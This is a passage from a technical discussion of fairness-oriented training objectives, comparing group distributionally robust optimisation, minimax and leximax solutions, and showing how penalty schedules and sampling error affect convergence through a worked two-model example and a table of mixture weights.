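*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the largest average loss among the groups instead of using fixed weights. Singh and colleagues note that Sagawa and colleagues' formulation is equivalent to minimax fairness. With a vanishing ridge penalty, it therefore has the same problem with the minimum-norm solution. On separable data with a homogeneous model, minimising the exponential version of group DRO under a growing norm limit also leads to the maximum smallest margin. If only one classifier achieves this margin,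 exact group DRO, weighted training and ordinary training all approach that classifier.

When several classifiers have the same worst-group loss, group DRO can be worse than ordinary training at choosing between them. Suppose each example in the three-example problem is a separate group. The largest group loss is $e^{-\rho}$ for every $a$ between 0 and 1, so group DRO does not distinguish between these classifiers. Ordinary training minimises the sum of all three losses, and its solution approaches the lexicographic one.

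These methods agree when only one classifier maximises the smallest margin, which may help to explain the earlier finding that minimax training rarely beats ordinary training for flexible models. But real networks have finite norms and don't always reach the best fit. Singh and colleagues also cite Sagawa and colleagues' finding that flexible models can generalise poorly under group DRO too, even when they fit the training set almost perfectly.

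### When the sample grows and the penalty shrinks

In practice a developer often uses a smaller penalty when more data are available. The two-model example shows why the relative rates matter. Suppose a sample gives every loss correctly except group 1's loss under $h_2$, which comes out as $0.40 + e$ instead of 0.40. With a ridge penalty on the mixture weights, the solution is

$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e}{4\mu},$$

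or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. If $\mu$ shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, $w$ approaches 1/2. If it shrinks faster, $w$ jumps to 0 or 1 depending on the sign of the error. Neither schedule leads to 1/3.

The first of these outcomes holds in general. If every group's sample loss is within $\delta$ of its true loss under every model, the earlier proof gives $\|\theta_\mu\|^2 \le \|\theta^\circ\|^2 + 2\delta/\mu$. The solution therefore approaches a minimum-norm minimax solution whenever $\mu$ and $\delta/\mu$ both go to zero. With more data, the method finds that solution more reliably, even if it isn't leximax-optimal.

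Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat (2026) prove in *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability* that, for convex training problems with several solutions, a limit of solutions on changing datasets still solves the limiting problem if the solutions stay bounded and the objectives converge in a suitable sense. They also warn that a penalised method can give stable answers for each fixed penalty even when the unpenalised problem is unstable.

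In the two-model example, the minimax solutions have this property but the leximax solutions don't. For any positive $e$, the leximax optimum on the sample is $h_1$ alone, so the limit as $e$ shrinks to zero is also $h_1$. On the true losses, $h_1$ is minimax-optimal but not leximax-optimal.

The exponential loss can smooth out this jump only if $c$ is not too large. The next table gives the weight on $h_1$ when $e$ is $\pm 0.0005$, which is about one standard error for a 40% error rate measured on a million people. The correct weight is 0.33.

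| $c$ | $e = -0.0005$ | No error | $e = 0.0005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

At $c = 10$ the answer is stable but far from the leximax optimum. At $c = 40$ the exact minimiser is closer, but the noise can move it almost anywhere. Limiting the effect of the noise here requires the error $e$ to be small compared with $\exp(-0.233c)$, where 0.233 is the gap between the largest and second-largest losses at the optimum. So $c$ can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size. The sequential method does better in this example if the developer adds a slack of 0.002 to the bound on the largest loss. This slack exceeds the error, so every mixture passes the first stage, and the second stage gives $w = 1/3$.

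None of the theorems discussed here gives a general schedule for $c$, the penalty or the slack under which every rank of the population losses converges to its leximax value. Such a theorem would need conditions on the set of loss vectors as well as on the sample size, because even exact losses do not guarantee convergence on an unstable set. There is also no bound for the third and lower ranks that a developer could compute from the data at a given $c$.
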